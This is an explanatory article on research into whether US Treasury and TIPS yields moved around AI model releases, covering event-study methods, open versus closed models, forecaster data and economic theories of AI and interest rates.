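Andrews and Farboodi tracked yields on ordinary Treasury bonds with 1 to 30 years left to maturity and inflation-protected ones (TIPS) with 2 to 20 years left. They again used a window of 30 trading days (about six weeks) on either side of each release, and added a shorter window of 15 trading days on either side. The windows start before the release because some people see a model before the public does. For example, the testing organisation METR had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

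In a simple average over the 30 dates, yields at some maturities fell by more than 10 basis points and were still lower six weeks after the release. TIPS yields fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

Simple averages are misleading when windows overlap, though, and 30 releases in 38 months overlap heavily. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, three trading days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Any change in yields that day could belong to either model. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that splits each day's change among all the releases whose windows include that day. If these had been the only two, the equation for 27 February would be

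change in yield = α₀ + α₃ + e

Here α₀ is the typical change on a release day, α₃ is the typical change on the third trading day after a release, and e is everything else that moved yields. The regression estimates one such number for every day of the window, and adding them up gives the total change since the window opened. The method works only if every release has the same effect and the effects of different releases add up. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that it is imperfect but think it is better than ignoring the overlap.

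### Could chance explain the fall?

Bond yields, like share prices, move a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. A realistic daily standard deviation for the ten-year yield in these years is 6 basis points. With that figure, the calculation used earlier for the S&P 500 implies that chance alone would produce an average change of more than 17 basis points, up or down, about one time in twenty. A simple average fall of a little over 10 basis points is therefore not unusual by itself.

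Andrews and Farboodi tested the regression's estimates in two ways. One is the permutation test they also used for share prices, which compares the real release dates with 5,000 random sets of dates from the same years. It produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. If 2% of the random sets show a fall as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.04, because the test also counts equally unusual rises.

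The permutation test assumes that labs choose their release dates independently within each year. That is doubtful, since OpenAI, xAI and Google all released models within a week in November 2025. The time-shift test avoids this assumption by keeping the release dates fixed, shifting the whole history of yields up to 199 trading days earlier or later, and rerunning the regression at each shift. If releases are unrelated to yields, the result with the true alignment should look no different from the others.

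The time-shift test needs 199 days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi left out the eight releases after 7 July 2025. The test also assumes that yields behaved much the same way throughout the period. Because it uses less data and a more cautious way of calculating p-values, it is less likely to detect a real effect.

The study covers a dozen combinations of bond type and maturity, so a few could look significant by chance. To correct for this, Andrews and Farboodi compared the most extreme change across all the bonds with the most extreme change in each random or shifted set. The table shows the corrected p-values, including for two groups of releases explained below.

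| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 after which forecasters expected general AI sooner | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 after which forecasters expected it later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases together, only the permutation test with the shorter window is significant at the usual 5% level. Choosing the better of two windows also raises the chance of a false positive. The study notes that doubling the smaller p-value corrects for this. The corrected p-values are 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test, so the pooled result is borderline at best.

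### Sorting releases by what forecasters learned

A release can be good or bad news about AI progress, depending on what people expected. To tell the two apart, Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts on the Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will arrive. To count, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. More than 1,900 people have made forecasts on the question.

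The economists compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after it. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around those 17. Around the others, the changes were smaller and could easily be due to chance.

This comparison doesn't prove that the two groups differ, because noise can make a result significant in one group and insignificant in the other. The study's rank correlations are a more direct test. Andrews and Farboodi ranked the 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and again by how far yields moved, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation.

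| | Ten-year Treasury | Ten-year TIPS | Corrected p-value, all bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days either side | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.003 |
| 30 days either side | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.441 |

In the shorter window, yields fell most around the releases that brought the forecast date of general AI forward most. This is the study's best evidence that the yield changes are related to AI, because unrelated news, such as an inflation report, would not obviously produce this pattern.

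However, the p-value of 0.003 is probably much too small. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January 2025 and OpenAI released o3-mini the next day, so their 15-day windows share 29 of 30 daily changes. The two releases have almost the same yield and forecast changes, but the test treats them as independent. The same is true of Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, and of three releases in November 2025. The relation also does not hold in the longer window, although yields stayed low for weeks.

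The forecasts are also a rough guide to what people learned from each model. Both January 2025 windows include the release of DeepSeek's R1 and the sell-off that followed, which could have moved the forecast more than Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini did. A later forecast date for general AI also doesn't necessarily mean that a release was disappointing. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 supposedly disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Almost all of this movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the probability soon passed 95% and had little room to rise further.

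### Silicon Valley Bank and other news

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, two trading days before the release of GPT-4 and Claude 1. Investors rushed into government bonds, and the ten-year yield fell by roughly 60 basis points over the 30 trading days around the release. Hardly any of that fall can have been due to AI. In a simple average of 30 releases, this window contributes about 2 basis points to the average fall.

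Andrews and Farboodi checked how much their results depend on such cases by leaving out every possible set of one, two or three release dates. Yields still fell in every case around the releases that brought the forecast forward. The fall remained at least marginally significant at some points in the window when they left out any one date, but it lost significance when they left out certain combinations of two or three.

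To account for other news, they also controlled for surprises in economic data, the VIX, and the tone of economic reporting. The fall remained significant for longer maturities. In another check, they drew the random dates from lists of Federal Reserve meetings, Treasury auctions, technology conferences, and reports on inflation, jobs and retail sales. If yields fell only because laboratories happened to release models around such events, they should have fallen similarly around the random dates. They did not, at least for long-term bonds.

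These checks make it unlikely that one bank failure or one kind of scheduled announcement produced the whole result, but unrelated news could still have happened to push yields down in several windows. Yields fell around the releases that brought the forecast forward in each period (2022–2023, 2024 and 2025), which offers some reassurance, though the 2024 estimate rests on only three releases.

### How the result changed after 2025

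The study first appeared in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025). That version covered only 2023 and 2024, partly to avoid the turmoil over tariffs in 2025, and included DeepSeek as a fifth lab. Across the 15 release dates with complete windows, long-term yields fell by an average of more than 12 basis points from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after. The window that includes Silicon Valley Bank's collapse would alone account for about 4 basis points of an average over so few dates.

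For the September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi switched to medians, which a single extreme window can't distort. The median fall in yields was still more than 10 basis points for most maturities. The p-value was 0.038 for 30-year bonds and 0.150 for 10-year bonds. These values were not corrected for testing several maturities. The result was stronger in 2023 than in 2024.

Both 2025 versions also report a less-noticed finding that yields moved by ordinary amounts around releases, but fell more often than they rose. Andrews and Farboodi had expected large moves in varying directions, because yields should move a lot when investors learn a lot from a release, but not always the same way. The pattern they found could also have arisen by chance.

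The 2025 evidence from Metaculus was mixed too. Forecasters moved their date for "weakly general" AI, a lower standard, earlier, but their date for full general AI did not clearly change. The 2026 version uses the stricter question to sort the releases.

The economists also changed their conclusion. In July 2025, they wrote that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. In *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an article for a general audience, they said bond investors seemed unconvinced that AI would bring widespread growth. In the 2026 version, they conclude only that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and that the inferred direction of investors' beliefs depends on the economic model used.

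Press coverage was mostly of the 2025 versions, and some of it was wrong. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* reported that bond prices fell after releases, but yields fell, so prices rose. OMFIF's *MIT economists surprised by bond market reaction to AI* (2026) said that bonds had reacted to "every new breakthrough", but a median fall of 10 basis points means only that yields fell by at least that much around half of the releases. The blog Marginal Revolution quoted the abstract of Andrews and Farboodi's paper and answered "No" to the question in the paper's title, whether markets believe in transformative AI. Andrews and Farboodi had written that investors do take the possibility seriously. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* calls the pessimistic reading the conventional one, but disputes it.

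### Open models and closed models

Nearly all the models in the 2025 study were closed, meaning their developers kept the trained parameters private. Björkegren added open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and others. The resulting list has 23 open and 24 closed models, released between November 2022 and August 2025.

Long-term Treasury yields fell by about 10 basis points around the median closed-model release, as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose by about 10 around the median open-model release. Across all 47 releases, the change was close to zero. If both results are right, investors did not treat AI progress in general as a reason to accept lower yields, and Andrews and Farboodi found a decline because they studied mostly closed models.

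Björkegren then ran a regression that accounts for overlapping windows and the general trend in yields. The estimated changes were slightly larger than the medians. The table shows the change in the 30-year yield since the start of the window, in basis points.

| Trading day | Open releases | Closed releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days before release | +5.0 | −4.1 | 9.1 |
| Day before release | +4.7 | −12.2 | 16.9 |
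| Release day | +5.7 | −13.4 | 19.0 |
| 5 days after | +10.9 | −16.9 | 27.8 |
| 15 days after | +12.8 | −17.6 | 30.4 |

By the end of the window, the p-value was 0.01 for the closed releases, 0.06 for the open ones and below 0.01 for the difference between them. These are slightly too small, because when Björkegren tested the method on random dates, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 91% to 92% of the time. The changes in TIPS yields had the same signs but were about half as large.

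The rise around open releases is the weakest part of the result. It was often hard to distinguish from the general trend when Björkegren used medians, shorter windows or controls for other news. The difference between open and closed releases held up better. In one test, Björkegren kept the real release dates but assigned the labels "open" and "closed" at random, and few of the random splits produced a gap as large as the actual one. However, the gap lost significance in some tests that left out one or two pairs of releases.

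Open models also tend to be less advanced and are more often Chinese. Björkegren therefore split the releases by LMArena score and by how far each model was behind the best one, and split the open releases by whether the lab was Chinese. None of these splits explained the changes in yields as well as the split between open and closed models did.

### Two open releases that don't fit well

DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, and the ten-year yield rose by about 40 basis points over the surrounding 30 trading days. This seems to be weak evidence that open models raise yields, because ordinary economic news can explain most of the rise, as it can for the opposite move around Silicon Valley Bank's collapse. The Federal Reserve signalled fewer interest-rate cuts on 18 December, and a strong jobs report came out on 10 January. Few investors seem to have paid attention to V3 until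 late January.

R1 is a better test because investors clearly reacted to it. On 27 January 2025, when Nvidia fell 17%, the ten-year yield fell by about 10 basis points as investors moved money into safer assets. That was the one day when an open model undoubtedly moved markets, and yields moved in the opposite direction from Björkegren's average. A single day can't overturn an average of 23 releases, and a sudden panic about chip shares may affect bonds differently from a gradual change in beliefs about growth. But the fall suggests that yields react very differently to different releases.

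The estimates also become implausible when added up. Twenty-four closed releases at −17.6 basis points each would have lowered the 30-year yield by 4.2 percentage points, and 23 open releases at +12.8 basis points each would have raised it by 2.9 points. The yield stayed between roughly 3.4% and 5.1% throughout the period. The two effects and other news could have offset one another, but it seems more likely that the true effect of each release, if there is one, is much smaller than estimated.

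### Why the studies disagree about Metaculus

Björkegren also split the 47 releases by whether Metaculus users moved their forecast for general AI earlier or later. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields between the two groups. Both studies used the same Metaculus question and measured forecast changes over the same 15 trading days on either side of a release, so neither choice explains the disagreement.

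The most obvious possible explanation is the mix of open and closed models. If surprisingly good closed models lower yields and surprisingly good open ones raise them, a study that pools both would find little difference between good and bad news, while a study of closed models alone would find a clear one. Björkegren examined the two separately and found that good news went with a larger fall in yields around closed releases and a very slightly larger rise around open ones. This fits the explanation, but the estimates are extremely imprecise.

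Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis with 14 open releases from Meta and DeepSeek added, which provides a partial check. If open releases raised yields as much as closed ones lowered them, adding these 14 to the 30 closed releases would shrink the average fall by almost two thirds. Yields still fell around the releases that brought the forecast forward, though the result became less significant. Because the paper did not estimate the effect of open models separately, this result is compatible with their having the opposite effect, no effect or a weaker version of the same effect.

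The 2026 version of the other study also includes five dates after August 2025, when Björkegren's list ends. Four of those fall between 12 November and 11 December 2025, so a few weeks of bond trading could strongly influence the Metaculus split.

Chance could also explain the disagreement. The groups contain 17 and 13 releases, so moving a few between them could change the result, and the forecast may have moved only slightly around some releases. Of these explanations, the mix of open and closed models fits the evidence best, but the data are too noisy to confirm it.

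### Most of the fall comes before the release

In Björkegren's estimates, about 70% of the fall in yields around closed releases had happened by the day before the release. On the release day, the 30-year yield fell by an average of only 1.2 basis points, about what we would expect from random movement when averaging over 24 days. Andrews and Farboodi found a similar pattern, with yields starting to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release.

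Both studies suggest leaks as a possible reason yields fall before a release. Outside testers get early access to some models, and the odds on GPT-5's release date began to rise four days before it appeared. But these examples cover only the last week before a release, and yields begin to fall two or three weeks before. For leaks to explain the fall, bond investors would have had to learn about a model's quality that early, and often enough to affect the average. They would also have had to trade heavily on it without moving Nvidia's share price as clearly. Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual trading volume in Treasury bonds around the releases, but the market is so large that this is weak evidence either way.

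The fall in yields came early, which is a reason to doubt that the releases caused it. If investors learned something important from a release, yields should have moved most in the hours or days afterward, when anyone could try the model. Unrelated news could make yields drift at any point in the window.

### Which releases count

With windows this long, the choice of dates matters a lot. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of their study, Andrews and Farboodi moved the date for xAI's Grok 1.5 from 28 March to 15 May 2024, replaced OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) with o1-preview (September 2024), and moved the date for Gemini 2.0 from December 2024 to late January 2025. Each choice is defensible, because laboratories often announce a model, release a preview and open it to everyone on different days. But each change moves the window by several weeks, to a period with different economic news.

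Including 2025 mattered even more. The economists at first limited their main sample to 2023 and 2024 because policy changes in 2025 might distort the results, but more than half of the dates now come from 2025. The windows for Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1, for example, include the tariff announcements of April 2025, which moved bond yields sharply. An early check that extended the sample to May 2025 gave similar results, so there is no sign that the economists added the year to keep a finding that would otherwise have disappeared.

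Researchers could run a new test on the many models released in 2026, ideally choosing the releases and the window around each one before looking at the yields. Andrews and Farboodi's results suggest that yields should fall when a closed model leads forecasters to expect general AI sooner, while Björkegren's suggest that yields should rise around releases of open models such as Kimi K3.

More releases would help only to a limited extent, however, because yields move so much within a 30-day window. If the ten-year yield has a daily standard deviation of 6 basis points, its random movement over 30 days is about 33 basis points. Detecting an average change of 10 basis points would take roughly 44 windows that don't overlap, and only eight fit in a year. Even if laboratories released a model every week, collecting enough data would take more than five years. Researchers could get an answer much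 sooner if they could identify the day on which investors learn how good a model is, because a 10-basis-point change on that day would be distinguishable from random movement after only a few releases.

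## Why bond yields might fall on good news about AI

Long-term Treasury yields fell by about 10 basis points around releases of closed AI models, mostly when forecasters took the release as a sign of faster progress. This fall, if the releases caused it, contradicts the best-known theory of how AI should affect interest rates. That theory, from *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), is that yields should rise if investors expect AI either to bring rapid growth or to cause human extinction.

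Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a January 2023 forum post, where they took low interest rates as a sign that investors were "decisively rejecting" the idea that such AI would arrive within ten years. They revised the paper in June 2026.

### Why growth and extinction should both raise rates

People who expect either great wealth or extinction have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. The standard model puts numbers on this by assuming that an extra dollar is worth C^−γ to a person who consumes C a year. With γ = 2, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar a quarter as much. People lend until the value of the last dollar they give up today equals the expected value of the repayment:

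C₀^−γ = (1 + r) · β · (1 − δ) · E[C₁^−γ]

Here C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next, β is slightly below one because people are impatient, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve, this becomes

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²σ²

- r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.
- ρ is impatience, the extra return people want simply for waiting.
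- γ is risk aversion, which also measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.
- g is expected yearly growth in consumption.
- δ is the yearly chance of an extreme outcome after which money no longer matters, either extinction or a world so rich that nobody needs more.
- σ is uncertainty, the standard deviation of growth.

Uncertainty lowers the rate because people save more to protect themselves against bad years. With γ = 2, a 10% fall in consumption makes an extra dollar 23% more valuable, while a 10% rise makes it only 17% less valuable. The table shows the formula's results for ρ = 1% and γ = 2.

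| Beliefs | Growth (g) | Extreme outcome (δ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Real rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 0% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Faster growth | 3% | 0% | 2% | 6.9% |
| Some risk of extinction | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Much more uncertainty | 1% | 0% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Faster growth and much more uncertainty | 2% | 0% | 13% | 1.6% |

In the last row, the rate falls even though investors expect growth to double. Chow and colleagues use a simpler example with γ = 1 and no uncertainty, in which growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, which is how they define transformative AI that goes well, gives a real rate of 31%.

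They also discuss two exceptions, in which faster growth would leave real rates unchanged. If people care only about how much they consume compared with others, an extra dollar keeps its value when everyone gets richer together. It also keeps its value if AI leads to new goods, such as cures, that people badly want to buy. These exceptions could explain why yields didn't rise, but not why they fell.

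### Evidence from other countries

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates using surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. They compared expected growth over ten years with ten-year real rates. They took those rates from inflation-linked bonds where such bonds existed, and elsewhere subtracted expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. They also adjusted for the risk of government default.

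When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by an average of 0.53 points. The twelve estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 point, depending on the type of bond, the measure of growth and the time between surveys, and eleven were significant at the 5% level. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in rate changes. The evidence is also only a correlation, because a planned test using news about patents was unfinished in the paper's 2023 version. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, had found a weak or negative relation.

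The evidence cited for the effect of extinction risk comes from studies of individuals. For example, people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show how bond investors would respond to a small chance of everyone dying at once.

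### Turning the fall in yields into beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi used a version of this model to infer how investors' beliefs must have changed if the releases caused yields to fall. They assumed that AI would start to affect growth after about ten years, so they needed forward yields, the interest rates that investors expected after that point. These can be calculated by comparing bonds of different maturities. If a ten-year bond yields 2.0% and a twenty-year bond yields 2.2%, the forward yield for the second decade is about 2.4%.

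If investors come to expect lower growth, or think an extreme outcome is less likely, the model predicts that forward yields will fall by the same amount at every horizon beyond ten years. If they become more uncertain about AI's effect on growth, distant forward yields should fall more than nearer ones, because a small difference in the growth rate compounds into a large difference in wealth over time.

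Forward yields on TIPS, the inflation-protected bonds, fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points per release compared with ordinary dates. The fall was about the same at all horizons, so uncertainty seems to have played little part. In the model, the drop means one of two things, or a mixture of both:

| Belief that changed | Change per release | Multiplied by 30 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly consumption growth, with γ = 2 | −0.049 points | −1.47 points |
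| Yearly chance of an extreme outcome | −0.098 points | −2.93 points |

The growth figure is half the other because the formula multiplies growth by γ.

Andrews and Farboodi call these numbers surprisingly large. If consumption growth were 1.47 points lower for 30 years, people would end up about 35% poorer than otherwise. The 2.93-point fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome is just as hard to believe. That chance would have had to start at 2.93% or higher, and 2.93% a year adds up to 59% over 30 years. Investors in late 2022 would have had to think an extreme outcome was more likely than not within a few decades, unless other news raised their estimate between releases.

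The growth figure also depends heavily on γ. In the simple model, the cross-country average of 0.53 is an estimate of γ. With that value instead of 2, the total fall in expected growth would be about 5.5 percentage points a year, more than the growth rate of the American economy. Noise in the survey data probably makes 0.53 too low, but the model's results are implausible with either value.

Andrews and Farboodi also doubt the model's assumptions. The model assumes that everyone can insure against every risk, so that one average person's consumption determines all prices. It also assumes that AI's effect on growth is unrelated to the date of an extreme outcome, although more powerful AI would probably bring that date closer.

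### Ruling out one explanation

A second test needs fewer assumptions. It uses the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one extra unit of consumption in a particular future. The richer people are in that future, the lower this value is. It is zero after an extreme outcome, when a bond's payment is useless. An asset's price is the average, over all possible futures, of its payment times the discount factor.

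In a hypothetical example, a TIPS bond will pay one unit of consumption in 20 years. An ordinary Treasury bond will pay a fixed number of dollars, which will buy 0.6 units by then because of inflation.

| Future | Probability | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 60% | 0.7 |
| Very fast growth | 30% | 0.2 |
| Extreme outcome | 10% | 0 |

The TIPS bond costs 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, and the Treasury bond costs 0.6 times that, or 0.288. If the chance of the extreme outcome falls to 5% and the other two become more likely in proportion, both prices rise by 5.6%, and the TIPS yield falls from 3.7% to 3.5%. But the Treasury price is still 0.6 times the TIPS price, because both bonds are worthless in the extreme outcome.

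If investors had changed their minds only about extreme outcomes, the ratio of Treasury to TIPS prices would have stayed the same around model releases. Andrews and Farboodi found that it rose for long maturities, though the increase was only marginally significant for those of nine years or more. A lower chance of extinction or extreme abundance could still explain part of the fall in yields, but not all of it.

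The rise in the ratio suggests that investors expected lower long-run inflation. The ratio could also have risen because TIPS are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasuries. If nervous investors wanted bonds they could sell at any time, ordinary Treasuries would have gained more even with no change in expected inflation.

### If AI makes bond buyers poorer

In the basic model, good news about AI lowers yields only if investors expect lower growth, because the model treats everyone as alike. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, drops that assumption. AI that automates most work could make the owners of companies much richer while workers lose their wages. If the people whose saving sets bond prices expect to be worse off, they will save more and accept lower yields, even though the economy as a whole is growing faster.

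Suppose workers consume 60 and owners 40, and AI raises total consumption from 100 to 150 but cuts workers' consumption to 50. With γ = 2, an extra dollar becomes 44% more valuable to workers. In a model based only on total consumption, it would become 56% less valuable.

According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% in Maresca's model while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. The effect on bond yields is negative but "muted" at all maturities, so the model explains the direction of the fall in yields more easily than its size.

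This works only if something stops the owners from borrowing heavily against their future wealth, which would push rates back up. Chow and colleagues allow for a similar problem by subtracting a term for the income risk of the household that most wants to save. In their simplest version, that risk doesn't change when growth rises. But if AI makes the household's job less secure, the term grows and can outweigh the effect of faster growth on rates.

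A small change in assumptions can reverse the prediction. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that each household's share of the income from AI workers depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households in the model therefore race to invest beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race. Blockworks, a financial newsletter, pointed out that the same economist had reached dramatic conclusions in both directions.

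### A savings glut

In Ricardo Caballero's explanation, as Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, gains from AI go mostly to wealthy households, which save a larger share of their income. An extra $100 billion of income adds $10 billion to savings if it goes to households that save 10% of it, but $50 billion if it goes to households that save half. The extra savings push down interest rates even if nobody becomes poorer, and lower rates support high share prices and further investment in AI.

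Under this mechanism, shares should rise when yields fall, because the savings come from gains in wealth. The S&P 500 showed no clear rise around the same releases, but that test could easily have missed a gain worth more than a trillion dollars.

### Safer government debt

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that AI could make Treasury bonds safer. Faster growth brings in more tax revenue, so the government is less likely to default or to let inflation erode its debts. Investors accept a lower yield because they face less risk, even if they expect to be richer.

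PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* offers some support for the idea that yields fall because investors see debt as safer. The investment manager used a Federal Reserve staff model to split long-term yields into expected short-term rates and the term premium, the extra return for the risk of holding a long-term bond. A lower term premium explained about half of the fall in yields around AI releases. Safer debt could cause this, but so could anything else that makes investors want long-term bonds more. The other half came from lower expected short-term rates, which need a separate explanation. PIMCO suggests that people may be saving more as a precaution.

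Andrews and Farboodi checked the theory with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. If US government debt had become safer, insuring it should have become cheaper. But the cost of five-year insurance mostly moved as it did around random dates, even though five-year Treasury yields fell. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell after good news about AI progress, and the gap between corporate and government yields didn't widen, as it might have if only government debt had become safer. But AI could have made those companies safer too, which could have kept the gap from widening even if government debt had become safer.

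The swap evidence counts against the explanation that yields fell because investors saw less risk of default, but they may still have seen less risk of inflation. A government that lets inflation reduce the real value of its debts still makes every payment, so the swaps don't pay out. Investors who became less worried about inflation would bid up ordinary Treasuries relative to TIPS, which matches the change in the price ratio. But TIPS yields also fell, which less fear of inflation can't easily explain.

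### Insurance against an AI disaster

Investors may also buy assets that would hold their value if AI suddenly took away their income. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies this idea to AI shares. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, with some editing by hand. In its model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it, so the investor consumes 25% less. Investors can't buy stakes in private AI companies, so they pay more for listed AI shares as partial insurance. If the yearly chance of such a leap is 1%, AI shares in the model cost about twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares.

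Andrews and Farboodi note that the same fear could raise bond prices, since bonds would still pay out. A rough calculation suggests that a small change in belief would be enough to explain the fall in yields. Chen sets γ at 4, so an investor who consumes 25% less values an extra dollar 3.2 times as much. Each additional percentage point in the yearly chance of the leap would then lower the safe interest rate by about 2 points. A fall of 0.098 points per release would therefore require investors to raise their estimate of that chance by only about 0.045 points. Over 30 releases, their estimate of the yearly chance would rise by about 1.4 points in total, which is still a lot but more plausible than the basic model's figures.

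This explanation is weaker if investors fear extinction, because neither shares nor bonds are useful insurance if everyone dies. It also depends on investors trusting the government to keep paying bondholders through the upheaval.

### More investment should push yields up

Good news about AI could also raise yields through investment. If companies expect AI to be profitable, they borrow more to build data centres and have to offer higher returns to compete for savings. But yields fell around the closed releases.

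Companies may still be borrowing more when yields fall. Their borrowing could push yields up while another mechanism pushes them down by more. Companies might also delay irreversible investments until they know more about where AI is heading, so good news could reduce borrowing for a while.

### Data that could separate the explanations

The table lists some further tests. In each case, the data would have to change around model releases in the way the explanation predicts.

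| Explanation | What investors expect | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth for everyone | Lower consumption in general | Lower forecasts of long-run growth |
| Wealth shifting to owners | Workers lose, owners gain | Surveys of expected income, split by wealth |
| Savings glut | The rich gain and save more | Higher saving by rich households and rising shares |
| Safer government debt | Stronger public finances | Larger falls in yields for heavily indebted countries that gain from AI |
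| Insurance against disaster | A higher chance of a sudden loss | Safe bonds and AI shares rising together |
| Investment demand | More profitable projects | More corporate borrowing, with higher yields |

Surveys of forecasters would be the most direct evidence of why yields fall, but forecasters usually report their long-run expectations only a few times a year, while AI labs release models every few weeks. A special survey just before and after a major release would work better. Comparing countries may be more practical, because bond prices are available every day. If yields fell as much in a country with little government debt as in the United States, it would be unlikely that they fell because investors saw government debt as safer.

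None of these mechanisms explains why yields fell after good news about AI progress but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "bad" releases weren't really bad news, because they sorted the releases using forecasts of when general AI will arrive, not of how capable it will eventually become.

### Why lower yields are not a sign of disbelief

Investors who dismissed transformative AI would have no reason to buy 30-year bonds because a new chatbot was released. If such releases did cause yields to fall, some investors must have thought that AI could change growth, inequality, public finances or the risk of disaster. But the fall may be due to chance, in which case it is not evidence about investors' beliefs.

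Low yields are better evidence that investors doubt AI will sharply raise growth, but they mostly rule out only that investors are confident it will. Suppose growth stays at 1% for five years and might then jump to 30% for the next five. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the ten-year real yield depends on the chance of the jump as follows.

| Chance of 30% growth after five years | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
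| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 15.7% |

According to State Street, the ten-year TIPS yield was about 1.9% in April 2026, up from −1.1% in mid-2021. In this model, investors can't have been close to certain of explosive growth. But a 10% chance would raise the yield by only 0.8 percentage points, and yields often move by that much for other reasons. Most of the increase since 2021 had nothing to do with chatbots, because the yield had already reached 1.6% by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out.

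Yields may also fail to reflect the views of the investors who take AI most seriously. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to the original forum post, argues that betting on early transformative AI ties up money until the investor is either dead or so rich that the winnings matter little. It makes more sense for these investors to spend more now, but no single investor can spend enough to move interest rates much. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't appeared in interest rates.

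However, Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 study by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, who infer from big technology companies' investment and from industry forecasts that expected economic growth is high but very uncertain. Bond yields could stay low even if investors shared that view, as long as they expected the gains to go to someone else or were worried enough about the uncertainty.
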